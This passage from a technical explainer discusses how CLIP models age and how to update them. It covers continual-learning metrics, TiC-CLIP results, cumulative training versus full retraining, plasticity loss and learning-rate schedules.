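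*FreeMOCA* (2026), a method for updating malware classifiers, splits the average change into a positive part, which counts as improvement, and a negative part, which counts as forgetting. The split does not correct for a poor starting score, and gains on some tasks can still cancel losses on others if the changes are averaged before the split.

The definition of "forward transfer" also varies. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* uses only the score on the next step and subtracts the score of an untrained or reference model. In the invented example, the next-step scores are 50 and 52, so forward transfer would be their average, 51, minus that baseline. An untrained model should score close to zero when retrieving among 4,000 pairs, so the main difference between the two measures is that *TiC-CLIP* also counts years further ahead.

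### Reading scores against full retraining

Each of these formulas compares a model with itself or its predecessors. Forgetting also includes lacking abilities that full retraining would have given the model, and only a comparison with a retrained model can reveal this.

Full retraining has a relative backward transfer of +2.2 on the large TiC-DataComp and −6.6 on TiC-YFCC, even though Garg and colleagues trained each of its models from random weights, so none had anything to forget. The neutral point is therefore full retraining's score on the same dataset, not zero. A score of −4 is better than full retraining's on TiC-YFCC but about six points worse on the large TiC-DataComp.

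The simplest solution is to subtract the matrices. If $O_{i,j}$ is the score of a model fully retrained on the data up to step $i$, the gap is

$$G_{i,j}=E_{i,j}-O_{i,j}$$

Both models are tested on the same data and had access to the same years of training data, so neither test difficulty nor the amount of available data affects the gap between them. The average gap on earlier years is the method's plain backward transfer minus that of full retraining. The weighting problem also disappears, because both averages cover the same cells with the same weights. Plain backward transfer therefore works well for comparing methods on the same dataset, but comparing it with in-domain performance is misleading.

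Suppose that full retraining in the invented example gave the rows (60, 50, 45), (58, 64, 53) and (57, 61, 66). Its backward transfer would be 58.7 and its relative score −6.7. Sequential training's backward transfer of 54.3 would be 4.3 points lower, so most of its relative score of −11 would come from the earlier years' tests being harder.

With real data, the correction can raise or lower the estimate of forgetting. Sequential training on the large TiC-DataComp has a relative score of −8.7, but its backward transfer is 11.7 points below that of full retraining. The relative score alone understates the forgetting because a fully retrained model does better on old years than on its latest one.

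Full retraining at each of seven steps takes 28 times the compute of a single step, compared with 7 times for continual training. Garg and colleagues did full retraining at the medium and large sizes, but for the largest TiC-DataComp they report only its static scores, so their tables don't include the gap on old years' retrieval at that size.

Li and colleagues use a baseline that takes less compute. They subtract the scores of one model retrained on all the data up to the last month, which corrects for the difficulty of each month's test. But this compares early models with a model trained on more data. On TiC-YFCC, for example, the model retrained up to the second step scored 56.4 on the first step's test, while the one retrained on everything scored 67.1. The second-step model would appear to be 10.7 points behind without having forgotten anything. An organisation that can do only one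 full retraining run would do better to compare the retrained model with only the latest continually trained model, since those two have been trained on the same data.

Full retraining, which Garg and colleagues call the "Oracle", is not an upper limit. On the medium TiC-DataComp, cumulative training (which also replays old data) with a slightly larger budget scored 36.7 on earlier years, compared with 34.9 for full retraining. The gap can therefore be positive, meaning that the method did better than full retraining under that budget.

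### When static and dynamic tests disagree

A developer who looked only at static scores would miss much of what an update changes. Garg and colleagues compared yearly versions of models trained cumulatively on the large TiC-DataComp. Static scores improved only modestly in later years, but the average retrieval score on 2021 and 2022 data rose from 54.5 for the version trained up to 2020 to 61.2 for the version trained up to 2022. The static tests contain little data from those years, so they could not measure what the model learned about them.

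Dynamic tests can also miss a loss of general accuracy. At the largest size, sequential training scored slightly higher than cumulative training in-domain (68.9 against 68.5) but about 5 points lower on ImageNet (66.5 against 71.6). A developer who tested only on the newest data would choose sequential training despite its lower ImageNet accuracy.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Their continually trained models with the larger token budget all scored between 48.8 and 50.1 on a set of 22 static tasks. The same models differed much more on old web pages, depending mainly on whether their training had replayed old data.

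Garg and colleagues give a second example for CLIP, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. They say that when models were fully retrained, those trained with the stricter data filter, which uses CLIP scores, did 6 points better on static tasks than those trained with the basic filter, but more than 5 points worse on dynamic retrieval. In their results for cumulative training, the models with the stricter filter did better on dynamic retrieval too, with in-domain scores of 68.5 against 55.5. They do not explain the discrepancy.

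## Finding out whether a model has gone out of date

Anyone who knows roughly when a CLIP model's training data end can run the yearly tests on it, even if somebody else trained it. Garg and colleagues did this when they compared OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenCLIP models, whose data run up to 2022. The gap between the two groups varied by subject, and the age of the training data may not explain all of it.

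### OpenAI's models against newer ones

Garg and colleagues scored every model on retrieval with pairs from 2014–2016 and with pairs from 2021–2022, then plotted one score against the other. Larger models tend to do better on every year, so the recent scores alone would mostly reflect size. The plot shows how well a model does on recent data for a given score on old data. The gap of about 8 points on 2021–2022 data comes from this plot, in which the OpenCLIP models kept their performance.

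A second plot showed accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on its variants. The two groups were about level, with the OpenAI models slightly ahead, so these standard tests alone would have given no reason to replace the older models.

The researchers had to measure the wider gap for COVID-19 captions differently, because there are none from 2014–2016. They plotted each model's COVID score against its score on Flickr photos. There was almost no gap between old and new Flickr photos, probably because users upload much the same kinds of pictures every year. A model trained on data up to 2020, however, had few chances to learn what COVID captions refer to.

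On the yearly classification test, the OpenAI models were only about 1 point behind across all ImageNet classes. The gap was larger for motor vehicles, but *TiC-CLIP* reports it as about 4 points in the main text and about 7 in the appendix. Both figures seem to describe the same comparison, and the paper doesn't give the underlying scores for either.

On the large TiC-DataComp, the fully retrained models averaged 56.8% accuracy on motor vehicles for the latest training year and 50.7% for later years, a drop of 6.1 points. Over all classes, the drop was 4.8 points. As a share of the starting accuracy, the drop was 11% for vehicles and 12% for all classes, so it isn't clear that vehicles go out of date faster.

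### Age, data source and leaked test pairs

The two groups of models differ in training data as well as date. OpenAI used its own private collection, while these OpenCLIP models were trained on collections built from Common Crawl, which also supplied the test pairs. The OpenCLIP models might do better because the test pairs resemble their training data, rather than because of their dates.

An advantage of this kind could explain the result only if it grew over time, because a constant one would raise the 2014–2016 scores too. For example, if web shops increasingly wrote captions in a style that OpenAI's collection mostly left out, the OpenAI models would fall behind on recent pairs even if the subjects stayed the same. The COVID gap is harder to explain this way, since the subject was new.

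The gap might also arise because the OpenCLIP training data contained the test pairs. Garg and colleagues removed those pairs from the DataComp training sets, trained new models from scratch, and found the same pattern. Exact copies therefore don't explain the gap, though near-copies might still contribute. The check also doesn't rule out an effect of data source, because the retrained models still learned from the same pool of web data that supplied the tests.

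Separating the effect of a model's age from that of its data source requires models trained on the same source up to different years, such as the yearly TiC-CLIP models. Among those trained cumulatively, the 2022 model scored 6.7 points higher than the 2020 model on 2021–2022 retrieval, close to the 8-point gap between OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's models. The 2022 model had also had two more rounds of training, so it would have gained something even without newer data. Age is still probably the main reason OpenAI's model trails.

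Training data with a recent end date doesn't guarantee an up-to-date model either. Garg and colleagues found that the stricter data filter kept a larger share of the pairs from 2014–2015 than of those from 2021–2022. A model fully retrained on the strictly filtered data dropped in retrieval score between the 2016 and 2022 tests, compared with a model trained on data from the basic filter, although both datasets ended in 2022.

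### How quickly fully retrained models fall behind

Fully retrained models give a cleaner measure of ageing, because they have nothing to forget and their training and test data come from the same source. Relative forward transfer is the average difference between a model's scores on later years and its score on its latest training year. These are the results that Garg and colleagues got for full retraining:

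| Dataset | Latest training year | Later years | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-RedCaps | 36.8 | 33.4 | 3.4 | 9% |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 23.3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 33% |
| TiC-DataComp, large | 55.1 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 24% |
| TiC-YFCC | 50.9 | 26.9 | 24.0 | 47% |

The scores for the latest training year weight early models more heavily, as forward transfer does, so they differ from the usual in-domain averages.

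The speed of ageing clearly depends on the source, but the gap between model and test data also differs between datasets. TiC-DataComp has seven yearly steps, so its later tests are on average 2.7 years ahead of the model. TiC-RedCaps has four, so the average is only 1.7 years. Dividing the points lost by these gaps gives about 5 points a year for the large TiC-DataComp and 2 for TiC-RedCaps. These rates are rough, since the loss may vary from year to year. The Reddit data still seem to age more slowly, perhaps because they come from a fixed list of forums whose subjects don't change much.

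Models trained on more data lose a smaller share of their starting score, but not necessarily fewer points. The medium TiC-DataComp models lose fewer points than the large ones mainly because they start with such low scores. The fully retrained models have no yearly scores at the largest size, but the cumulatively trained models lose 11.7 points there, or 17% of their starting score, compared with 25% at the large size and 33% at the medium size. The largest models also used the stricter filter, so size may not be the only reason they lose a smaller share.

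Scores fall most on TiC-YFCC, which is surprising given that OpenAI's models had no trouble with new Flickr photos. Most of the loss in the fully retrained models comes in the first step after their training data end. They keep 57–58% of their score one step ahead and 48–49% two steps ahead, and the first model keeps 44% three steps ahead.

A likely reason is that people upload many similar photos of the same trip or event, and a random split puts some in the training data and some in the test data. The model then does unusually well on photos from the period it was trained on. Consistent with this explanation, the fully retrained TiC-YFCC model finds the right match for 78% of queries from its last period but classifies only 29.2% of ImageNet photos correctly. The 24 points probably reflect this bias, which Lin and colleagues had warned about, as much as any change in what people photograph.

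### Separating age from general improvement

A newer model often has more data, more training or a better design, all of which raise its scores on every year. To estimate the effect of age alone, one can subtract its lead on old data from its lead on new data. Let $M$ be the scores of the older model and $R$ those of a reference model with newer data. "Old" means test data from before the older model's data ended, and "new" means test data from after that point. The ageing gap is

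$$A=(R_{\text{new}}-M_{\text{new}})-(R_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{old}})$$

On the step 4 test, the TiC-YFCC model trained up to step 4 scores 78.0 and the one trained up to step 3 scores 41.1, a lead of 36.9 points. On the first three tests, the newer model leads by 5.0, 4.1 and 4.2 points, or 4.4 on average. The ageing gap is the difference between these leads, 32.5 points, so only a small part of the newer model's lead on the step 4 test comes from general improvement.

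This figure overstates what users would gain from an update, because it comes from testing the newer model on the last period it was trained on, and users will mostly give it later pictures. Comparing the models trained up to steps 2 and 3 on the step 4 data is fairer, because those data are new to both. The newer model leads by 41.1 − 28.9 = 12.2 points on that test. It also leads by 5.7 and 6.3 points on the first two tests, and subtracting the average of those leads, 6.0 points, leaves an ageing gap of only 6.2 points.

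### Concepts that change with time

The benchmark by Luo and colleagues, which includes a category of time-affected concepts, offers separate evidence on ageing. They set a threshold for each model using 2,000 ordinary images, such as handwritten digits and pets, and measured each image's similarity to the closest benchmark concept. The threshold is the similarity that only about 5% of these images exceed. A model counts as recognising a benchmark image if the image's similarity to its own concept is above the threshold.

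The rates below are for models released in 2021 and 2025. The figures for the other six categories are plain averages:

| Concepts | 2021 models | 2025 models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-affected, all images | 30.4% | 54.2% | 23.8 |
| Other six categories, all images | 67.1% | 74.5% | 7.4 |
| Time-affected, hard subset | 12.7% | 43.8% | 31.1 |
| Other six categories, hard subset | 26.9% | 53.9% | 27.0 |

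On all images, time-affected concepts gained 16.4 points more than the rest, as one would expect if the 2021 models had gone out of date. On the hard subset, the difference was only 4.1 points. The 2021 group consists of five OpenAI models, including the one whose poor matches define that subset, so the selection lowers the group's scores in every category. The results for all images are more informative, though the same model also helped to filter the full set.

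The groups also differ in model family and patch size. All four 2025 models belong to the SigLIP2 family and divide images into patches 16 pixels wide, while three of the five OpenAI models use 32-pixel patches. On the hard time-affected images, the two OpenAI models with finer patches scored 18.4% and 22.0%, and two of the three with 32-pixel patches scored 4.9% and 9.0%.

The amount of training data also matters. Two DataComp models released in 2023 have the same image encoder and were trained on data from the same 2014–2022 pool, but the one trained on more data scored 44.8% on the hard time-affected images, while the other scored 30.5%. Some models from 2022 and 2023, including a ConvNeXt model (56.7%) and an EVA-CLIP model (57.1%), also beat the 2025 average on the full set of time-affected images.

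A model's training data can also end long before its release. Apple published its series of yearly checkpoints in 2024, and the data for the first one end in 2016.

The benchmark's images are another reason for doubt, because an image generator made 16,135 of the 30,752 in the full set. The time-affected images all came from a single source, either web search or image generation, but Luo and colleagues don't say which. If a generator made them, the benchmark partly measures whether a CLIP model recognizes the generator's version of a concept. The results are consistent with older models struggling with changed concepts, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from age.

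### Whether the models encode dates

A model that can date objects might be easier to check for being out of date. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, tested 37 models on 10,091 pictures of objects such as cars, phones and ships, each labelled with the year the object first appeared. They completed the phrase "Was built in the year" with each year from 1700 to 2024, and took as the model's estimate the year whose text vector was most similar to the picture's vector.

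The best model was off by 6.2 years on average, and the best OpenAI model by 6.8. The best model's error was 2.6 years for cars but 33 years for musical instruments. The error also depended on the wording of the text. An OpenAI model was off by 48 years when the text was only the year, and by 9 when it was the full phrase.

CLIP models clearly encode dates to some extent, but this doesn't show whether a model is up to date. OpenAI's model came close to the best one although its data end in 2020. A model can place a 1960s car in the right decade and still fail to recognise a car launched last year. A test of ageing would need separate errors for objects that appeared after a model's training data ended, which Tekaya and colleagues didn't report.

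### Checking a model in practice

The evidence above suggests the following procedure for a developer who wants to know whether a model needs updating.

1. Find out when the training data end. If the publisher doesn't say, score the model and a newer reference model on each year's data and look for the year in which the reference starts to pull ahead.

2. Collect dated test pairs from before and after that point. For data up to 2022, the public test lists from Garg and colleagues will do, and their code includes example commands for scoring an OpenAI model. For later years, the developer has to collect new pairs, for example product photos and titles sorted by upload date. Every period needs the same number of candidates, ideally several thousand.

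3. Choose a reference model of similar size with newer data. For years up to 2022, Apple's yearly checkpoints work well because they share a source, and Garg and colleagues also released fully retrained models. Scoring the 2018 and 2022 checkpoints on one's own pictures gives a first idea of how fast the subject ages, even before testing the model in question.

4. Calculate the ageing gap. The gap combines four scores, so with three draws of 4,000 pairs per period its standard error is at most about 0.9 points if the errors are independent, and a gap of less than 2 points could be noise. It's also worth testing both models on data newer than either of them, since that is closer to how people will use the updated model.

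5. Repeat the calculation for separate subjects, especially new products, events and words. Suppose that 5% of queries concern a new subject and the model loses 40 points on them. The overall score then falls by only 2 points, which is easy to miss, although the model is nearly useless for those queries.

If the model is out of date on only one narrow classification task, a small add-on may be enough. *T-QPM* (2026), for example, keeps the CLIP model frozen and trains a small module on each new period's data. If the model is also out of date for search or on many subjects, it needs training on newer data, and the developer has to decide whether to continue from the old weights or train from scratch.

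## Continuing from the last checkpoint or retraining from scratch

A developer who has kept the old data can retrain from scratch or use a warm start, which continues from the last checkpoint and replays the old data. Garg and colleagues compared the two on all three of their datasets. The warm-started models came close to the retrained ones on yearly retrieval, but at the larger sizes they scored up to 4.7 points lower on ImageNet unless they got extra training.

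### Three procedures

Let $C$ be the compute budget for one time step. At step $t$, the procedures work as follows:

- Full retraining starts from random weights, trains on all the data up to step $t$, and uses $tC$ of compute.
- A restart also begins with random weights and trains on all the data, but it uses only $C$.
- Cumulative training starts from the weights of step $t-1$, trains on all the data up to step $t$, and uses $C$. Garg and colleagues call this version Cumulative-All, because others replay only some of the old data.

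The budget for full retraining grows with the data, so the model makes about the same number of passes over the data every year. Cumulative training has the same budget every year, so it makes fewer passes each year. It also shuffles old and new pairs together, so most of each batch is old. In the last step of TiC-DataComp, pairs from 2022 make up about 13% of the data.

### What they cost

Over $T$ time steps, cumulative training uses $TC$ and full retraining uses

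$$C+2C+\dots+TC=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C$$

Over $T$ time steps, full retraining takes $(T+1)/2$ times as much compute as continuing from the last checkpoint. If each step of continued training takes compute $C$, full retraining on the seven steps of TiC-DataComp takes $28C$ instead of $7C$, or 4 times as much. On TiC-YFCC and TiC-RedCaps, which have four steps each, it takes $10C$ instead of $4C$, or 2.5 times as much.

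*TiC-CLIP* also reports a 2.7-fold reduction in compute, from cumulative runs that were given more compute than normal. On the large TiC-DataComp, the normal amount for the whole sequence was $2.7\times10^{19}$ multiply-accumulate operations. This left a gap on ImageNet, so Garg and colleagues reran the sequence with $4.1\times10^{19}$, about 50% more. Full retraining took $1.1\times10^{20}$, 2.7 times the larger amount. At the largest size, they added about 30%, and full retraining took 3.1 times the increased amount.

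All of these ratios are relative to retraining from scratch every year. The seventh fully retrained model alone takes $7C$, as much compute as all seven steps of cumulative training together. A developer who needs only the 2022 model would therefore save no compute by training year by year from 2016. Cumulative training saves compute only if the developer also needs the earlier models or already has a recent one. Updating a 2021 model with the 2022 data, for example, takes $C$ instead of $7C$.

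Retraining less often also shrinks the saving from cumulative training. Full retraining in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022 would take $16C$, or 2.3 times as much as cumulative training, but the models would be a year out of date half the time. Li and colleagues used a similar schedule as the baseline for their language models. They retrained seven models, roughly one every two years, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as each of their larger continual runs. But the continual model had trained on 440 billion tokens by the end, and the last retrained model on 220 billion. When both were trained on the same number of tokens, the retrained model was still better.

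A developer can also combine the methods. Six cumulative steps followed by one full retraining run take $13C$, less than half the compute of retraining every year. An occasional full run also lets the developer change the model's architecture, which a simple warm start does not, and remove the influence of data they have since had to delete.

### Scores on fixed tests

This table shows the final models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

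| Dataset | Cumulative | Cumulative, extra compute | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 32.2 | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 24.0 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| TiC-DataComp, large | 48.9 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, strict filter | 71.6 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| TiC-DataComp, extra-large, basic filter | 63.5 | not reported | 66.0 |

Cumulative training matches full retraining on the two small datasets. The gap between the two methods is 4.7 points on the large TiC-DataComp and 1.7 points on the extra-large version with the strict filter. Garg and colleagues put the gap with the basic filter at 4%, but the scores in their table differ by 2.5 points.

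Extra compute closes most of the gap between continued models and models retrained from scratch on all the data. The final models in the extra-compute column had more total training than the retrained models, about 50% more at the large size and 30% more at the medium and extra-large sizes. This probably explains part of the cumulative model's surprising 4.5-point lead over the retrained one on the medium dataset. At the two larger sizes, the continued models needed the additional training to get within about half a point of the retrained ones.

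ImageNet is also a relatively unfavourable test for cumulative training. Averaged over all 28 static tasks, the cumulatively trained models with extra compute did slightly better than full retraining at both the large size (51.3 against 50.4) and the extra-large size (66.7 against 65.8).

Li and colleagues found a small gap for language models too. On their 22 static tasks, the fully retrained model scored 50.6, half a point above the best continual one. A model trained first on web pages from May 2013 alone, then on the other 113 months all at once, scored 49.9, so some of the gap may come from starting with one month's data rather than from making many small updates. The gap is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.3 points.

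### Scores on yearly retrieval

Cumulative training comes closer to full retraining on retrieval. On the large TiC-DataComp, it scores 57.3 on the latest training year (58.6 for full retraining), 62.1 on earlier years (64.3) and 41.2 on later years (41.8). Garg and colleagues describe their results on yearly tests as within 1% of full retraining, which is a little generous for the earlier years at this size. On TiC-RedCaps, cumulative training matches or slightly beats full retraining on all three measures.

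The small gap on the latest year is interesting because cumulative training gives the newest data very little training. The extra-large runs process about 12.9 billion pairs in total, or 1.85 billion per step. Using the yearly counts after basic filtering, and assuming that each step samples evenly from all the data so far, the final models make this many passes over each year's pairs:

| Data from | Cumulative training | Full retraining |
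|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 2017 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Total compute is the same, but cumulative training uses much of it to repeat the oldest and smallest batches. In the last step, the model doesn't get through all the data once, so training skips more than a third of the 2022 pairs. The same should be true at the large size, where the ratio of compute to data is nearly identical.

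This imbalance may partly explain why the continued models fall behind on ImageNet and why extra compute helps them. The retrieval scores suggest that a model can learn most of what is new in a year from a sample of that year's pairs, presumably because many pairs cover the same subjects.

### How badly a restart does

Garg and colleagues report that restarting did much worse than cumulative training on the two small datasets. On TiC-YFCC, the final restarted model classified 5.2% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 29.3% for cumulative training. On TiC-RedCaps, the scores were 11.7% and 32.2%. On TiC-YFCC, the restarted model also had a lower average over the 28 static tasks, 12.9 compared with 29.6.

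The restarted TiC-YFCC runs may have left out the old data, although *TiC-CLIP* states that a restart trains on all the data so far. A model trained on all of it should do roughly as well on earlier years as on the latest one. On yearly retrieval, the restarted models scored 41.4 on their latest training year but only 13.2 on earlier years, which is lower than their 18.6 on later years that they had never trained on. One would expect this pattern from a network trained on the newest data alone. The paper also compares the method to sequential training with random initial weights, which suggests the same explanation.

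If so, the fair comparison is with sequential training, which uses the same new data and compute. The warm start still does better, with 17.3% against 5.2% on ImageNet and 48.4 against 41.4 on retrieval from the latest year, so the old weights are worth keeping when the budget is only $C$.

These results are weak evidence about loss of plasticity, because the restarted network gets much less total training than the continued one. Earlier training could have slightly reduced the continued network's ability to learn, and its extra training could still have kept it ahead. Detecting a small effect requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch for the same total amount, as in full retraining at the last step. At the large size, that fresh network scores 4.7 points higher on ImageNet, but the uneven passes over the data could explain some or all of the difference.

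### Why warm starts might hurt

In their conference slides, Garg and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as common wisdom and give loss of plasticity as the reason, citing Ash and Adams. In that study, warm-started networks fitted the training data as well as networks trained from scratch, but did worse on new photos.

The damage from warm-starting varied by dataset and model type. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photos), a warm-started network got 35.0% right and a fresh one got 41.4%. On SVHN (house-number photos), the scores were almost equal, at 93.5% and 93.6%. Logistic regression, a simple model whose training can't get stuck in bad local solutions, lost at most 0.9 points.

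They also simulated a steady stream of data by adding 1,000 photos at a time and training to convergence after each addition. Warm starts took far less time than retraining but fell further behind in accuracy as the data grew. In another experiment, the accuracy gap was larger when the first round had a smaller share of the final data. This matters for yearly CLIP updates because the first step of TiC-DataComp holds only 8% of the filtered pairs.

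Ash and Adams then tried to remove the gap by testing combinations of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both rounds of training. Some warm-started networks caught up with the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that the second round of training had mostly overwritten the first. Penalties on large weights and two other forms of regularisation improved both warm-started and fresh networks, so the gap remained.

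Part of the cause may be that new photos produce much larger gradients than photos the network has already fitted. The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, called shrink and perturb, reduces this imbalance. Before each round, it multiplies every old weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}}+p,\qquad p\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad 0<\lambda<1$$

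With $\lambda=1$ and no noise, the method is an ordinary warm start, and with $\lambda$ close to 0 it is nearly a fresh start. Shrinking makes the network less confident but usually doesn't change its top-ranked answer. In their tests, smaller values of $\lambda$ tended to give better accuracy but longer training. Garg and colleagues did not include the method in their CLIP experiments.

### The ImageNet test

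To check for this damage, Garg and colleagues ran their ImageNet test with two, four and eight stages. They split the training photos at random into equal parts and added one part to the data at each stage. They trained a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), the same type of network as the image encoder in their CLIP models. Training took as many steps as 300 passes over the full dataset, divided evenly between the stages.

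| Number of stages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (full retraining) | 80.9% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 4 | 80.6% |
| 8 | 80.0% |

The two-stage run repeats the design of Ash and Adams's main experiment, in which their network lost 3.6 points on CIFAR-10. Here the drop is 0.1 points. This training used image augmentation and weight penalties, along with a decaying learning rate and far more photos than theirs.

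The staged runs train on some photos much more than others. With eight stages, the network goes through the first eighth of the photos about 815 times and the last eighth about 38 times, while a single run goes through each photo 300 times. The overall drop of 0.9 points is small for such an imbalance. It is also a rough upper limit on the damage from loss of plasticity in this setting, because it includes the effect of training less on the later photos.

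The test is harsher than CLIP training in one way, because CLIP training usually stops well before the network overfits. If warm starts do little harm after hundreds of passes over the data, overfitting to the first batch of data is unlikely to be a serious problem for CLIP models.

The test is easier in other ways. The parts are random samples of the same photos, so the data stays similar from stage to stage, whereas web data changes from year to year. Even the last photos get 38 passes, while cumulative CLIP training gives the newest pairs less than one. The classifier also learns from clean labels instead of captions. So it isn't surprising that eight stages lose less than a point on ImageNet, while seven yearly steps lose 4.7 points on the large TiC-DataComp. The ImageNet result doesn't explain what caused that larger loss.

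The loss also roughly triples each time the number of stages doubles, from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9 points. Three differences are too few to extrapolate from, especially without repeated runs, but the loss could exceed one point over 20 or 50 updates.

### Plasticity over longer sequences

*Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) suggests that the problem does appear in modern networks if training continues for long enough. Over a long sequence of tasks, vision transformers got steadily worse at learning new ones, though they did better than a simpler type of network.

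Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the word-embedding table. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Forgetting the earlier languages doesn't directly affect this measure.

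At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because the other languages had taught them something useful. Eventually every model learned more slowly. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh cycle, or 56 batches of data, in the model with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the decline began later in larger models, but that the delay grew more slowly than model size. They also found the decline in models that trained on a constant mixture of languages, so it doesn't require sudden changes in the data.

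Seven yearly steps may therefore be too few for the effect to appear in the CLIP models in *TiC-CLIP*, which have about 150 million weights. The comparison is loose because language models have a different task and different data. Still, it suggests that a developer who plans to keep training one model for many years should occasionally train a new one from scratch to check for a gap.

### Learning rates for yearly updates

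The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. CLIP training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the rate rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum. It then falls along a cosine curve, so that after $s$ of the remaining $S$ steps it is

$$\eta(s)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

By the end of a training run, the learning rate is almost zero. Continuing at that rate would hardly change the model, so the rate has to be raised again for each yearly update. Garg and colleagues tested how far and how abruptly to raise it.

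They got the best results by using a warm-up in the first time step only. On the large TiC-DataComp, the first model scored 29.9% on ImageNet with a warm-up and 24.1% without. In later steps, the warm-up was slightly harmful. These are the scores of cumulative training on the same dataset:

| | Warm-up in every step | Warm-up in the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Retrieval, latest training year | 53.0 | 57.3 |
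| Retrieval, earlier years | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Retrieval, later years | 39.5 | 41.2 |

According to the slides, a gain like this often corresponds to two to three times as much compute, but they include no calculation to support this. As an exception, Garg and colleagues kept a short warm-up in the later steps of the extra-large runs, a tenth of the length of the first one, to keep training stable.

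They also found that the maximum rate should stay the same in every step. They tested this on the medium TiC-DataComp, where the first step had a maximum of 0.00025. Later steps with other maximums gave these final ImageNet scores:

| Maximum rate in later steps | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 16.3% |
| 0.0001 | 19.0% |
| 0.00025 | 24.0% |
| 0.0005 | 10.1% |
| 0.001 | Training crashed |

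This differs from ordinary fine-tuning, where people usually lower the learning rate. The difference is probably because these models are far from fully trained after the first step, and each yearly update is as long as the first run. A lower rate then leaves the model undertrained. The rule doesn't apply to short updates. Li and colleagues found that monthly updates of language models worked best with a maximum learning rate 30 times smaller than in the initial training.

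Raising the learning rate abruptly makes the training loss jump at the start of each update. Garg and colleagues saw this in every cycle, but the loss then fell faster than it does in training from scratch. The jump alone is therefore not a reason to stop a run.

TiC-CLIP tests a schedule called Const-Cosine, designed to avoid raising the learning rate again at each update. After the initial warm-up, the rate stays at its maximum and falls only during the last 20% of training, when the developer needs a usable model. The next update continues from the checkpoint saved just before the fall. Because it doesn't build on the final phase, the schedule adds 20–30% to the compute for cumulative training in the paper's experiments.

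These are the ImageNet scores with each schedule:

| Dataset | Cumulative, cosine | Full retraining, cosine | Cumulative, Const-Cosine | Full retraining, Const-Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 29.3 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 33.2 |
| TiC-RedCaps | 32.2 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 36.2 |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 24.0 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 28.9 |

Const-Cosine removed the jumps in the loss and raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, but it also raised accuracy for full retraining. The gap between the two methods didn't narrow overall, since it shrank on the medium TiC-DataComp but grew on the other two datasets. Garg and colleagues conclude that the jumps may be harmless.

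The higher accuracy may also be limited to small datasets. At the larger sizes, the schedule was tried only for full retraining, where it scored 1 point lower than the cosine schedule on the large TiC-DataComp and 0.3 points lower on the extra-large one. Its main advantage at those sizes would be that the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

### Continuing from released weights

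Garg and colleagues continued training their own models. Many developers would instead start from a released model, and two studies from 2026 show that this can go wrong for reasons unrelated to new data.

In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026), Mehta, Chen and colleagues continued training several released models on 12 million filtered web pairs. With the standard OpenCLIP training code, average accuracy on ImageNet and its variants fell from 57.7% to 55.0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and from 63.1% to 40.2% for SigLIP, a related model from Google. Google trained SigLIP with a different loss, which may explain part of its larger drop. Accuracy fell in the first epoch and was hard to recover, even when the model continued training on its original data, so a change in the data can't be the cause.

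Mehta and colleagues blame the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If a developer has only the weights, these averages start from zero, and the early steps push a well-trained model in poorly estimated directions. Their remedy is to rebuild the averages by running through the data for five epochs before changing any weights.

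With the same modified loss, the OpenAI model scored 54.9% without the rebuilt averages and 59.5% with them, which supports this explanation. The full method also raised the model's average retrieval score from 57.5 to 64.1, but training took 8.6 hours, compared with 5.5 for the standard code.

A developer who trains the original model can avoid the problem by saving the averages along with the weights. Apple's published yearly checkpoints probably include the averages, because the files are 1.8 GB. A model with 150 million weights takes up about 0.6 GB, and storing two averages per weight would add the other 1.2 GB.

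The temperature in the CLIP loss is another setting that can get lost. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, trained the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model for one more epoch on 3 million web pairs. Average accuracy on 12 tasks fell from 61.8% to 57.9% when they set the temperature to 0.07, the usual starting value for CLIP training, but rose to 62.9% when they set it to 0.01.

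The reason is that the temperature determines which wrong pairings still affect the weights. Suppose that an image's similarity to its own caption exceeds its similarity to a wrong caption by a margin $\Delta$. The gradient on the wrong caption is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

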